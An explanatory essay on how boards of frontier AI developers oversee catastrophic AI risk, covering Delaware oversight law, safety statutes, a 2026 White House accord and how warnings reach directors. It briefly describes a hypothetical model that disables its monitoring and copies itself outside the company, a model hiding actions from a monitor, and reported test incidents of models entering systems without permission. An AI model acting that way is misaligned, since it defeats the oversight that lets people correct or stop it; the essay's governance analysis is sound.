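# How Boards of Directors Oversee Long-Term AI Risk

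## Boards of directors and long-term AI risk

A board of directors is the group of people legally responsible for a company. The board appoints the chief executive, oversees that person's work and can dismiss them. The company's management is the chief executive and the other executives who run it day to day. A few companies now build artificial intelligence (AI) that could do severe and possibly irreversible harm. Long-term AI risk is the chance of such harm from future or newly capable AI. Inside these companies, only the board can overrule a chief executive who misjudges that risk. But directors work part-time, and they learn most of what they know about the technology from the executives they oversee.

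### Who sits on a board and what it does

Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs Anthropic and many other American companies, the board either manages the company's business or directs the people who do. It acts by majority vote, so a single worried director cannot order anything without persuading colleagues. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove directors. The OECD, which publishes principles of corporate governance, describes two-tier systems in other countries, where a supervisory board of outsiders, often with employee representatives, sits above a management board made up entirely of executives.

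The average board in the S&P 500, an index of large American listed companies, has 10.7 members, according to the *2025 US Board Index* (2025) by the executive search firm Spencer Stuart. Of these, 9.2 are independent directors, who are not employees of the company and have no material business tie to it. Among independent directors, 31% are current or former chief executives and another 28% come from finance. Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026) reports that current and former chief executives made up 37% of newly appointed directors, up from 30% a year earlier, and that the average age of new directors was 60.

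The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE, 2026) requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. For a director to count as independent, the board must determine that the director has no material relationship with the company. The test concerns a director's ties to the company, so a director can pass it while knowing nothing about how the company's products work.

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, can have unusual boards, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) counted seven board seats in early October 2026. Common shareholders elect two directors (chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei), preferred shareholders elect one, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial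 stake in the company, elects four. One of the trust's seats was vacant. The trust's choices include Vas Narasimhan, who also runs the drug company Novartis, as Anthropic noted when it announced his appointment.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, lists Daniela Amodei as both president and chair of the board. It is common for an executive to chair the board that oversees executives; in 39% of S&P 500 companies, the chief executive is also the chair. After the sale, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the trust would still elect a majority of the directors. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Anthropic classes itself as a "controlled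 company" under the rules of Nasdaq, where it plans to list. On the NYSE, that status exempts a company from having a majority of independent directors.

Boards meet infrequently. S&P 500 boards averaged 7.1 meetings in the 2025 count, and 32% of them met five times or fewer. Directors of private companies reported roughly seven to nine meetings a year in the Private Directors Association's *Private Company Governance in 2026*. In *Time Commitment*, a survey by the search firm Egon Zehnder, most respondents put the whole job, including preparation and informal conversations, at 20 to 40 days a year. Even 40 days is less than a fifth of a full-time executive's working year, and the average independent director in the S&P 500 sits on two listed companies' boards.

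Boards hand parts of their work to committees, small groups of directors who study one subject and report back. Most American listed companies have three or four, according to The Conference Board's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*. Nearly every large company has one for audit (the accounts and internal controls), one for pay and one for nominating directors. A Delaware board can give a committee almost all of its powers, but not those over the bylaws or most matters that need a shareholder vote. The full board remains responsible for the result, as the OECD stresses.

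Risk committees are rare outside banking and insurance, where regulators require many companies to have one. Spencer Stuart found them at 57% of financial companies in the S&P 500 and 1% of information technology companies. In other industries, the audit committee often oversees risk as well. That arrangement suits risks that show up in the accounts, and 59% of audit committee chairs have a financial background. Judging whether a new AI model could deceive the people testing it requires different expertise.

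In a decision such as the release of a new model, management does the work and directors oversee it. Management's staff train the model, test it, write up the results and propose a launch date. Directors approve the strategy and budget behind the model, decide how much risk the company will accept, ask whether the tests could have missed something, and replace a chief executive who ignores the limits they set. Directors have a duty to "manage or oversee the management of the corporation", according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, and in large companies they mostly oversee. The duty of oversight, a separate matter, covers what the law requires them to monitor.

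### Why directors depend on management for information

Directors take no part in daily operations, so they know less about the company than its executives do. Larcker, Seru and colleagues (2025) write in *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom* that this gap can be severe. Employees measure something, executives decide which results matter and turn them into slides, and directors read the slides and ask questions. Management has chosen the type of information, its structure and its framing before directors see it. Directors can ask for more, but only about things they suspect exist.

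The Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, and on experts whom the company has chosen with reasonable care. Without such a rule, few people would take the job, since nobody working 30 days a year can personally check a large company's records. But the rule also gives directors little legal reason to question a reassuring report, at least until a warning sign appears.

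The gap between what executives and directors know can do harm even when executives are honest. *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, by Adams and Ferreira, presents a mathematical model of a chief executive whose board both advises and judges them. Sharing information with the board improves its advice, but the board may also use that information to revise its opinion of the chief executive's ability. The chief executive therefore has a reason to withhold some of it. In the model, directors may do better to commit in advance to monitoring less. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that simply making a board tougher may not make it safer, because executives may tell it less.

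Another explanation is that boards have limited capacity. *Are boards designed to fail?*, a review of research on boards, treats directors as a group that must obtain, process and share information, and traces poor monitoring to demands on the individual director, on the board and in the firm. On this view, even a diligent and well-motivated board can fail because it has too much to absorb. The two explanations point to different remedies, since longer briefings help if executives are withholding information but may make matters worse if directors are already overloaded.

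Evidence from boards supports the general worry. Larcker and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which the accounting firm Deloitte found a gap between the information directors thought important to a company's performance and the measures they received. More recently, 53% of directors surveyed by Corporate Board Member, a publication for directors, said they do not often get real-time data between meetings.

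Many companies can tolerate a delay of seven weeks. A refinery changes little between January and March, so an old report on it is still roughly right. A frontier AI developer, however, may have replaced its main product in that time. In explaining why Anthropic struggled in the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz mentions a strong rival model, Astra, and users' dislike of three versions of one model line, Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. A board on the average schedule would have met about twice in that quarter.

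New models can also be dangerous in ways that nobody anticipated. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of models that can take in very long documents. Testers had reason to ask what a model had learned about biology in training. Once a model could read a large body of material during a conversation, it could help with things it had never learned, so the earlier assessment needed revision. Directors who had approved a safety plan based on that assessment would have had no way to notice the change themselves.

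Campos and colleagues propose that companies set limits and plan safeguards before a model exists, leaving only measurements and an open-ended search for surprises to be done during training and before release. This saves engineers time, but the most important facts about a model may then emerge in a short stretch between two board meetings, just when management most wants to launch.

AI itself might narrow the information gap between directors and management. Larcker and colleagues imagine directors questioning an AI tool with access to all the company's data, so that they no longer depend on what management chooses to present. They also note that the tools make mistakes, that directors would have more to read, that lawyers may not want the board to have unlimited access, and that a director with that much information comes close to being a manager. Frontier developers face a further problem,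 because the tool would probably be one of the company's own models, and the board might be asking it about risks from that same model.

### What counts as long-term AI risk

Campos and colleagues cite expert warnings about risks ranging from cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to human extinction. Three examples show what such risks might look like to a board.

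One long-term risk is loss of control over a model. Suppose a developer lets a model work for days inside the company's computer systems, writing and running code. The model pursues an aim that nobody intended, switches off the monitoring that would reveal it, and copies itself to computers outside the company. The developer may then be unable to correct it or shut it down. The first sign might be an odd entry in a log. An engineer could report it or explain it away, and a report would have to pass through several layers of management before any director heard of it.

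A second example is a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The model does what its user asks, and the danger comes from the user. Someone with harmful intent and some training, but without the skill to finish the work, might get past the model's safeguards and obtain the missing expertise. That person would keep what they had learned even if the developer withdrew the model the next day, and the developer cannot withdraw a model that anyone can download.

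The third risk is AI research that speeds itself up. When models do a large share of the work of building better models, each generation can shorten the wait for the next. People then have less time to test a system before its successor arrives, and may come to rely on AI to check AI. Unlike the other two risks, this one may be something a company is pursuing on purpose. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop" as Anthropic's core business plan, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't do this. Management may therefore present the same development to directors as a strategic success and also list it as a hazard in the risk report.

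Boards have long experience with the kinds of losses that ordinary AI risks cause. A hiring tool may discriminate against older applicants, who then sue, or a company may spend heavily on an AI project that never works. These harms can be serious, especially for the people a biased system turns away, but a court can award damages, and the company can fix or drop the tool and carry on. Larcker and colleagues describe boards as busy with AI topics such as competitive impact, investment, staff training and reputation. These topics mostly concern the company's own fortunes, whereas long-term risk falls largely on people outside the company, and there may be no chance to try again after a failure.

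The boundary is not sharp. A cyberattack that cuts off a city's power for an afternoon is recoverable, but one that disables a country's grid for months might not be. "Long-term" describes how grave and lasting the consequences would be, not how far away they are, so a model due for release next month can carry a long-term risk. If a board puts off the subject because it seems distant, management may make the important decisions before the board considers them.

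### Companies that build frontier AI and companies that use it

An insurer that buys an AI model to process claims has duties of care over how it uses that model. Its directors can ask what the supplier tested, limit what the system may do, and end the contract, but they have no say in how the supplier trains the model or who else it serves.

A frontier developer's own product may cause the harm. The company's leaders decide whether to train a more capable model, how to guard it against theft and when to release it. They also decide, often without saying so, how much danger the public will bear. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets that limit at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues argued in 2025 that regulators should set such limits for AI too. At the time, no AI developer had explicitly set one for itself, so each company's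 limit was only implied by its safeguards.

Some companies belong in both groups. Google develops frontier models through Google DeepMind and also uses AI throughout its business, and the board of its parent company, Alphabet, must oversee all of this alongside search, advertising and cloud computing. Frontier developers are the main concern here because their boards are the ones that could stop a company from building or releasing a dangerous model. Directors of banks, airlines and oil companies have relied on specialists for information about rare disasters for longer, and their experience is useful where the boards of AI companies depend on specialists in the same way.

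The protection a frontier developer's board can offer against long-term AI risks depends on what directors hear about those risks, who challenges that information, and what the directors can do in response.

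## What directors are bound to oversee

Delaware law requires directors to try in good faith to have a system that reports the company's central risks to them, and to act on its warnings. Judges developed this duty of oversight, which no statute sets out, in lawsuits where shareholders blamed directors for disasters the directors said they had not foreseen. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, so rulings about health care, banking, ice cream and aircraft companies are the best available guide to what their boards must know about dangerous models.

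### How Delaware courts built the duty

For much of the twentieth century, directors of Delaware corporations could trust their employees until something gave them cause for suspicion. The state's Supreme Court took that view in 1963, when it declined to hold the directors of the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers liable for price-fixing by employees.

The Delaware Court of Chancery moved away from that position in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark, a health-services company, had faced federal charges over payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and it paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Shareholders then sued the directors for failing to notice. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing and the company promised closer supervision. He also wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure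 that the company has reporting systems "reasonably designed" to give executives and the board timely and accurate information about both legal compliance and business performance (quoted in Simpson Thacher, 2020).

Allen made it much harder to hold directors liable. They would have to pay for losses they knew nothing about only after "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system. He called such a claim possibly the hardest to win in corporate law, and the law firm Jones Day, in *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), wrote that this was still true. A board can therefore fall well short of what Allen said it should do without any director having to pay.

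The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to report suspicious transactions to the government. Shareholders sued the directors and lost. The board had set up a program against money laundering and received reports on it, and the program's failures did not prove that the directors had acted in bad faith.

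Since *Stone*, shareholders can win by showing that directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system" (as given in Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials). They can also win by showing that directors had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, usually by ignoring warnings, which lawyers call red flags. Either way, the directors must have known that they were neglecting their duties. The court classed such neglect as a breach of the duty of loyalty. Directors may therefore have to pay damages themselves, because a Delaware company's charter can excuse them from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

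Few claims survived this test until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries sold only ice cream, and in early 2015 listeria in its ice cream killed three people. The company recalled all its products, shut every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to the law firm Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. Management had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak. According to VanHofwegen's case summary, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the shareholder who sued said that these reports did not appear in the minutes of that year's board meetings.

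Blue Bell argued that it followed government food-safety rules and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Supreme Court unanimously let the suit go ahead. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no procedure requiring management to report problems. Executives could follow every regulation and still leave the directors ignorant. Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) notes that the claim was again one of disloyalty. Food safety was "mission critical" to an ice cream company, so its directors had to make a good-faith effort to hear about it themselves.

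Two years later the Court of Chancery applied *Marchand* to Boeing. Two 737 MAX airliners had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the audit committee concentrated on financial risks, and that management reported on safety only when it chose to. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn found that these facts, if true, showed that the board had no real system for overseeing safety. She also found that the first crash was a red flag. The directors had allegedly treated it as a public relations problem and accepted the chief executive's assurances. Zurn inferred bad faith partly from a director's untrue public statements about how closely the board had watched the aircraft's safety.

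Both rulings decided only whether a case could continue, and neither found any director liable. At that stage, judges assume the alleged facts are true and draw reasonable inferences in favor of the person suing. Boeing's directors then settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

### Would a board that heard nothing breach its duty?

Suppose that the directors of a frontier developer have never received a report on catastrophic model risk, and that one of the company's models then causes a disaster. The argument that they breached their duty has four premises:

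- The duty of oversight covers a company's central risks.
- Model safety is a central risk for a frontier developer.
- Directors who hear nothing about a central risk are acting in bad faith, and are not merely careless.
- Someone has the right to sue them.

The duty covers more than financial reporting, since the Blue Bell and Boeing cases both concerned product safety. But Delaware judges have been much more forgiving when directors misjudge a business risk than when they let a company break the law. In 2009, Citigroup shareholders argued that the bank's directors had ignored signs that the subprime mortgage market was collapsing. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claims, reasoning that the duty does not make directors liable for failing to predict the future. Taking risks is part of running a business, and a judge who knows how a risk turned out can easily mistake bad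 luck for bad faith. Directors cannot defend lawbreaking in the same way, because they have no right to choose it as a strategy.

A 2022 ruling on the software company SolarWinds involved a risk closer to AI. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in one of the company's products and used it to enter the systems of customers, including US government agencies. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was critical to such a company but dismissed the shareholders' suit, partly because they had not shown that SolarWinds itself broke any law. He did not rule out an oversight claim about a pure business risk in an extreme case.

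Catastrophic model risk has features of both kinds of case. A developer that releases a model early to beat a rival takes a commercial risk, and Chandler's reasoning would protect its directors if the model sold badly. If the model helps someone make a weapon, the loss falls on people who never agreed to the risk, as it did on Blue Bell's customers and Boeing's passengers. But Blue Bell and Boeing were subject to detailed public safety regulation, while frontier developers until recently had almost no such rules to violate.

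Anthropic's directors would find it hard to deny that model safety is central to the company. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. US securities law requires a majority of directors to sign such a filing, so they could not later claim that they had been unaware of the danger. Directors have also had smaller warnings. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems without permission during testing, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments.

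Alphabet's directors could more easily argue that AI safety is not mission critical, because the company earns most of its money from advertising, whereas Blue Bell sold only ice cream. I doubt that defense would succeed, since Boeing also made military aircraft and satellites and the court still treated airliner safety as mission critical.

 

Bad faith is the hardest premise to establish. According to an analysis published by JD Supra, a legal publisher, *Marchand* suggests that judges may infer a breach when regular board reports contain nothing on a critical compliance issue, especially one of public safety. The law firm Goodwin (2019) stresses that shareholders must still show that directors were "conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs" or ignored red flags. A director who sincerely believed that the company's safety team was handling the matter may have been careless,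 but carelessness does not establish bad faith.

The SolarWinds case shows how little a board may need to do to defeat the inference. Its directors had assigned cybersecurity to two committees, one of which received a briefing on it. The full board then went more than two years without discussing the subject before the attack came to light. Glasscock thought this was poor oversight but not an utter failure, because the committees existed and at least one had done some work.

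If no warning ever reached the directors, shareholders also lose one of their two ways to win, which is to prove that the board consciously ignored a warning. They would have to prove instead that the board had no real system for receiving warnings. A developer with a safety committee that meets a few times a year has some system, even if management decides everything the committee hears. Directors therefore face much more legal risk under Delaware law if they never arranged to hear bad news than if they receive a softened version of it.

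Executives who withhold information from the board may face more legal risk than the directors. In a 2023 ruling on McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that a company's officers also owe a duty of oversight, which includes reporting serious warnings upward. A head of research who deliberately hid an alarming test result could breach that duty even if the directors had done nothing wrong.

Shareholders can sue directors over oversight, but people injured by a model cannot, because directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. A shareholder must bring a derivative suit, which is filed on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. The shareholder must have owned shares at the time of the failure, and must usually persuade the judge that the current board could not decide impartially whether to sue. The rules can be stricter in Texas, where SpaceX, which owns the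 AI developer xAI, is incorporated. Texas allows listed companies to block derivative suits by anyone holding less than a set share of the stock, up to 3%.

Shareholders who sue also need evidence before they can get much information from the defendants. The Blue Bell suit depended on minutes that the shareholder obtained by demanding the company's records. Delaware narrowed the right to demand records in 2025, and shareholders can now normally get formal documents such as minutes and board papers but seldom executives' emails. Gaps in the minutes can still help a plaintiff, so boards have reason to be careful about what they record.

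Damages compensate the company for its own losses, which may bear little relation to the total harm. Blue Bell's recall and closures hurt both the company and its customers. But if a model helped someone spread a lethal virus, the deaths could far outweigh the developer's losses, which could not exceed what the developer was worth. Any damages would also come after the deaths. Fear of a suit might make directors more careful beforehand, and Boeing's settlement did require changes to its board's oversight of safety. But that fear is weaker when insurers pay and courts excuse everything short of bad faith.

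The argument is strongest against the board of a company whose main business is frontier AI, if that board has no committee, schedule or procedure for hearing about catastrophic risk. It probably fails against a board that has all three, even if the board learns little from them.

### What safety statutes and public benefit law change

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) weakens the objection that model risk is only a business risk. Since January 2026, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have had to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a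 model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

A developer that disregards its framework now breaks the law, so its shareholders could allege lawbreaking, which was missing from the SolarWinds suit. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size, but an oversight claim depends on the violation, not the size of the fine. However, developers write their own frameworks and can make their commitments vague enough to be difficult to violate.

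Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main operating company. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in the company's charter and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. A board that delays a profitable model for safety reasons can therefore cite a legal duty to consider the public.

Outsiders still cannot enforce that duty. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe them no duty merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in an unlisted company they must together own at least 2% of the shares. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, at which a 2% stake would be worth $28 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, so Anthropic's sale of shares to the public would open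 such suits to many more investors. Winning would remain difficult, because directors satisfy the requirement to balance interests with any informed and disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance the interests does not count as bad faith when the directors had no conflict of interest.

As of early December 2026, no Delaware court appears to have ruled on an oversight claim about the safety of a frontier model. Shareholders have brought other suits about AI, mostly over what companies told investors. In 2025, for example, Apple's shareholders sued over its statements about when new AI features for Siri would be ready.

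The suit closest in subject followed a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the company violated California's computer-fraud law. They argue that OpenAI cannot avoid liability by saying its models acted autonomously. The claim is against the company for the harm itself and does not concern directors' duties. A shareholder suit might follow if the company suffered a large loss. Duball also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about cybersecurity months earlier, and a shareholder would want to know whether the board had any way of hearing them.

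### What European and state rules ask of boards

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific than Delaware law about how a developer should organize oversight. Signing is voluntary, and companies that follow the Code can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

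The eighth commitment in the safety chapter covers who is responsible for systemic risk, the Code's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Code distinguishes the "management body in its supervisory function", roughly the board of an American company, from the same body in its executive function, meaning senior management. A company can meet the commitment by giving oversight to a specific committee of the supervisory body, such as a risk or audit committee. It should make particular executives responsible for managing the risks. An executive who does not run the business activities that create those risks, such as a chief risk officer, should support and monitor that work. The management body must also monitor whether these people have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information.

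Someone must then check whether the whole arrangement works. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that the company decides who does the checking, but the results must go to the management body or an equivalent such as a board. Blue Bell's directors had no such arrangement for listeria. The Code also lets a company assign oversight to "another suitable independent body", so the directors who can dismiss the chief executive may not receive the findings.

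SB 53 requires large developers to give their directors a narrower set of information directly, namely employees' reports of danger. Developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel for employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

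Once a report arrives, a director can no longer say that nobody raised the problem, and ignoring it could support a legal claim that the director disregarded red flags. But the provision covers only some employees and depends on one of them coming forward, and a quarterly report may reach directors after the model is already on sale.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, places duties such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents on the developer as a company. It gives the board no role of its own, so the company can leave these duties entirely to management.

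### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

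The accord describes four layers of controls and audits, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
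- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- A board committee of independent directors oversees the work. The staff who operate the controls report to it, as do the auditors inside and outside the company, and it makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

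The most important change for directors is that the committee is supposed to hear from people other than the chief executive. Shareholders of Blue Bell and Boeing alleged that warnings stopped with management because nobody was required to pass them on to the board.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some after the companies met with the administration's AI task force on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitment on boards is weaker, because the White House said only that the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review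 compliance with the accord, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Supporters can fairly say that the accord quickly achieved what legislation had not. Duball describes a Congress at an impasse and a president who opposes federal AI legislation. The signatories disagree about how dangerous the technology is, but all accepted outside assessment and a role for the board. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg calling the accord "a start", and the accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the accord as a path to self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but one that leaves questions unanswered.

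The main criticism of the accord is that nothing enforces it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no means of holding companies to it. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the danger. The administration has applied some informal pressure. In October its task force told AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Such a warning may influence companies that want the government's goodwill, but directors cannot tell from it what would happen if they missed a deadline.

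The accord's wording also leaves companies a lot of freedom. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different levels of rigor. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these points open. The auditors also have no deadline, as Stan observes, so a board committee could hold its January meeting before it has any external findings to discuss. A committee that reviews only compliance with the accord might correctly find all four layers in place even though the company's next model is more dangerous than the last.

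The accord could still matter in a Delaware court. Directors who have publicly promised a board committee would struggle to claim that they did not know they needed one, and the Boeing ruling shows that a judge may hold public statements about safety oversight against them. But if the committee meets and receives reports, even poor ones, shareholders will find it much harder to prove an utter failure of oversight.

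## How information about AI risk reaches directors

Directors of a frontier developer can learn about a dangerous model from the chief executive, the chief risk officer, internal audit, external assessors or confidential staff reports. The chief risk officer tracks and challenges the risks the company takes. Internal audit is an in-house team, independent of management, that tells the board whether risk controls work. External assessors are organizations that examine the company's models or controls. These sources differ in who writes the report, who can change it before directors read it, and what it tends to leave out.

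### The chief executive's account

Most information about a model reaches directors in papers that have passed through several managers and then the chief executive, each of whom can edit them. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) expects such papers to include a register of known risks and a heat map, which charts how likely and how severe each risk is. They might also include documents about particular models.

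The chief executive can see what every team is doing, knows the launch plans and can act on a director's question the same day. But the board also judges the chief executive, whose account of AI risk is therefore likely to include little evidence against decisions that management has already made. Even an honest account leaves out anything the executives haven't heard about.

### How a chain of managers loses warnings

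Most warnings can fail to reach the board even when each level of a company passes on most of what it hears. Suppose a tester finds that a model hid its actions from a monitor. The finding has to go through the testing team, its research director, the head of safety and the chief executive. If each of the four passes it on with probability 0.7, it reaches directors with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24, so the board would miss about three of every four such warnings.

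Now suppose that an outside assessor studies the same model separately, and that half the time it finds the problem and tells the board. Directors hear nothing only if both routes fail, so the chance that they hear something is:

1 − (1 − 0.24) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.62

That improvement depends on the assessor doing its own tests. If it works only from the testing team's records, a result that the team explained away is missing from both routes. The team writes up the finding with probability 0.7. After that, the finding has a 0.34 chance of getting past the three remaining levels and a 0.5 chance of reaching the board through the assessor:

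0.7 × [1 − (1 − 0.34) × (1 − 0.5)] = 0.47

The assessor now adds 0.23 to the original probability of 0.24, compared with 0.38 before. Even if the board hired ten more assessors to read the same records, it would hear at most 70% of the warnings. Shortening the chain would help about as much as an assessor who relies on those records. If the research director briefed the board directly, a warning would pass through only two levels and reach the board with probability 0.49.

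In a real company, managers probably pass on routine findings almost every time, but awkward ones, such as a reason to postpone a launch, much less often. An average would then overstate the chance that the most important warnings reach directors.

### The three lines model and the chief risk officer

Many companies organize their reporting on risk according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, publishes. The model divides the work as follows:

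- The teams that make and sell the products also manage the risks those products create. At an AI developer, these are the research and product teams.
- Risk specialists, often under a chief risk officer, help those teams and challenge them.
- Internal auditors check whether the whole arrangement works and tell the board.

Product teams and risk specialists are part of management, while auditors report to the board. External assessors can give the board a further opinion.

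The model's origins are obscure, but it spread quickly after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, when regulators began to recommend it to banks. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% of those familiar with the model said their organization followed it. In a 2021 survey of heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88%, and 96% among financial institutions. Schuett found no sign in 2022 that the big technology companies or the smaller AI laboratories had adopted it, although the big companies appeared to have internal auditors.

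In this model, the chief risk officer writes an assessment of the company's risks that is separate from those of the product teams. Schuett recommends that the officer report both to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. If the officer reports only to the chief executive, the latter can soften the assessment or keep it from the board. Reporting directly to the committee makes that harder, though an officer whose pay and promotion depend on the chief executive may still soften the assessment.

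Even a fearless risk officer depends on other people's data. Critics of the model whom Schuett cites say that risk specialists may not realize they see only what the product teams choose to show them. The specialists may also work too closely with the people responsible for profits, or lack the skill to challenge them. This lack of skill is likely to be a bigger problem at a frontier developer than at a bank, because the people best able to judge a test for hidden deception may be the ones who designed it. A risk officer who relies on their judgment is in the same position as the assessor in the calculation who works from the testing team's records.

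Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. Its popularity weakly suggests that it does, but companies that used it have still had scandals, which is weak evidence against it. The model might even do harm by creating a false sense of security, since each group can assume that another has caught the problem.

### What studies of banks found

The evidence is better for one part of the model, the risk officer, because the financial crisis put many banks under severe strain at the same time. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at just over 70 large listed American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive and one of its best-paid people, since high pay suggests standing inside the company. It also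 scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included a director with banking experience.

Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better operating results and better stock returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, the risk of extreme losses, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by how far a bank's shares fell on its worst trading days. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk and a higher return on assets the next year.

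*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examines whom banks' risk officers reported to. The sample contained 372 American banks, with details about risk officers for only some of them. During the crisis, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had smaller stock losses and a higher return on equity than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Conventional signs of good governance, such as board independence, mostly had no significant link with performance, and some had a negative one. Independent directors may not help much if their information comes through the chief executive.

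The main objection to both studies is that cautious owners may both appoint a powerful risk officer and stay out of subprime mortgages, so the officer appears to have prevented losses that the bank would have avoided anyway. Ellul and Yerramilli used each bank's score from the year before, so a bad year could not have affected the score it was compared with. That doesn't rule out the possibility that a new chief executive strengthened the risk function and cut risky lending at the same time.

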